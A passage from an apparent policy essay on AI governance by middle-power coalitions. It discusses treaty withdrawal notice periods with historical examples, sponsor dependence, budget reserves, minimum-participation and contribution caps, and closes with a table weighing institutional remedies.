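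Leicht says that two campaigning organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have at least been honest about what their plan would require. He says it would have middle powers threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. A coalition that carried out such a threat would be unlikely to receive American models for testing afterwards.

Leicht thinks these countries have little influence over developers and should concentrate on how people and companies use AI within their borders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for his view of their influence. Only 22% of the provisions in the study were in binding law. Outside the European Union, the researchers found no binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had power to act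 on their findings. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful than Leicht, and conclude that governments could close many of these gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement.

The members would also have to stay together under pressure. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* describes four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty, and using AI from several sources. A government that aligns with Washington may not want to share much sovereignty with a group that annoys Washington. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India gain influence partly by delaying commitments and keeping ties with both sides. A firm pact would reduce that flexibility.

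Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues that separate talks with each country favour Washington, so middle powers need to be able to decide as a group. It also warns that if every member has a veto, the least ambitious one determines how fast the group acts. Majority decisions would be faster, but a member that kept losing votes could make its own deal with the sponsor.

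In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht also discusses his estimate that it would cost middle powers about $500 billion over four years to build frontier models themselves. That is $125 billion a year, which is two and a half times OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 but less than a fifth of what five American technology companies expect to invest that year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the five companies' expected investment at more than $700 billion.

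The governments would also have to resist American pressure throughout those four years. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj worries that an estimate this large could become an excuse to do nothing. Brookings suggests aiming lower, at critical and regulated uses where security and legal control matter more than price. Systems built for those uses might keep a hospital or power grid running after a dispute with Washington, but they would not let an institute test the next American model before its release.

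### How much notice a sponsor should give

The simplest protection against a sponsor's departure is a rule requiring the sponsor to give notice. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined such rules in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). A right to leave can make governments more willing to join, because they know they can withdraw if circumstances change. A long notice period weakens that reassurance.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from a treaty that limits the computation used to train AI. Only about 28% of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's data have a notice period of four months or less. Finke bases the recommendation on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty suddenly gets enough chips to catch up with the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about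 four months, so a leading member would need to be free of the treaty within that time to stay ahead.

Finke's four-month period is meant to protect members that may need to leave. Members that depend on a sponsor instead need to keep what it supplies until they can replace it. Finke would also let the treaty expire after five years unless members agreed on conditions for relaxing it or extended it by two years. If no outside country could develop frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

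Older treaties vary widely:

| Treaty | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea withdrew in 2003, but many governments dispute that its exit was valid |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
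| START, 1991 | Six months | Russia and the United States later replaced it |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Twelve months | Nobody has left |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of the treaty requires three.)

All of these treaties except the naval one allow a country to leave only if extraordinary events threaten its most important interests, but each country judges for itself whether such events have happened. A country can also stop cooperating without leaving. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to START, in 2023 and never gave notice of withdrawal.

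A notice period helps members only if they can replace the sponsor's contribution before it runs out. Suppose a sponsor pays 60 of an annual budget of 100, and the other members need twelve months to find new money. Four months' notice would leave a gap of eight months, so they would need 40 in reserve. With a year's notice they would need no reserve, if the sponsor kept paying throughout.

Computing power takes longer to replace than money. The shortest planned construction time for a very large data centre is twelve months, by the figures Finke uses, and members might first have to find land, electricity and chips. Even a long notice period might not be enough to replace access to unreleased models. Members could keep testing the models they already had, but those would soon be out of date, and members would be no better prepared when the notice period ended unless another developer gave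 them access.

One argument for easy exits, from Aarne and Petrie, is that if every party can quickly stop complying, a state that breaks an agreement gains only a small lead, because the others can respond at once. Members might therefore want the sponsor to give long notice before withdrawing its supplies, but want the right to end their own obligations on the day it leaves. The sponsor would see that as unequal, though its departure does the most harm.

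### Remedies and what they cost

A *minimum-participation clause* is another way to protect members from being left with the work. Under this clause, an agreement binds nobody until enough parties have joined. The four members in the earlier research example could use one to make sure that either all of them worked or none did.

A clause that requires a minimum level of participation can give a new party a veto. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once it was ratified by industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, which accounted for about 36%, refused to ratify. The remaining countries accounted for about 64%, but only 47% without Russia, so Russia could hold up the treaty. It did not ratify until late 2004.

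A cap on contributions can also greatly reduce a coalition's budget. Suppose that a sponsor would give 60 to a coalition and the other contributors 40. If no party may pay more than 22% of the budget, and the others still give 40, the total falls to about 51, of which the sponsor pays 11. The coalition would then lose less if the sponsor suddenly withdrew, but only because it already goes without most of the sponsor's money.

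A vote cap needs the sponsor's consent, and the sponsor has most reason to refuse when it feels strongest. Members don't need that consent to build up a reserve, train evaluators and buy computing power. As in the earlier example, the sponsor may stop paying sooner if it sees that members can manage alone, but they would lose much less when it does.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
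|---|---|---|---|
| Vote caps | Capture through formal votes | The sponsor may refuse to join or rely on informal control | Limited. Intelsat adopted a 40% cap, but only after the United States had achieved its early aims |
| Contribution caps | Collapse or hollowing when the largest funder stops paying | A smaller budget unless other members pay more | Mixed. The ceiling on WHO dues did not cover voluntary gifts, which made up most of the budget |
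| Endowments | Retaliation and sudden loss of money | The sponsor must give up money early, and protection fades as it runs out | One close case. Meta's trust protected the Oversight Board's pay but gave it no say over general policy |
| Rotating chairs | The sponsor's control of the agenda | Less continuity, and a reluctant chair can stall the work | Weak. Rotation did no clear harm in laboratory groups, but the Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting when Libya refused its turn |
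| Independent secretariats | Hollowing, and dependence on the sponsor's staff | Salaries, and possibly less access to the sponsor's secrets | Moderate. Organisations with more than 50 staff died less often, though the data probably exaggerate the difference |
| Minimum-participation clauses | Members left to do the work alone | Late joiners can demand concessions or block the agreement | Mixed. Most bodies that Kosfeld and colleagues' players set up included everyone, but the Kyoto clause gave Russia a veto |
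| Backup technical capacity | Collapse after the sponsor leaves, and excessive demands while it stays | Expensive duplication, and the sponsor may feel freer to leave | Strong in theory, but no AI coalition has yet replaced a sponsor's unreleased models |
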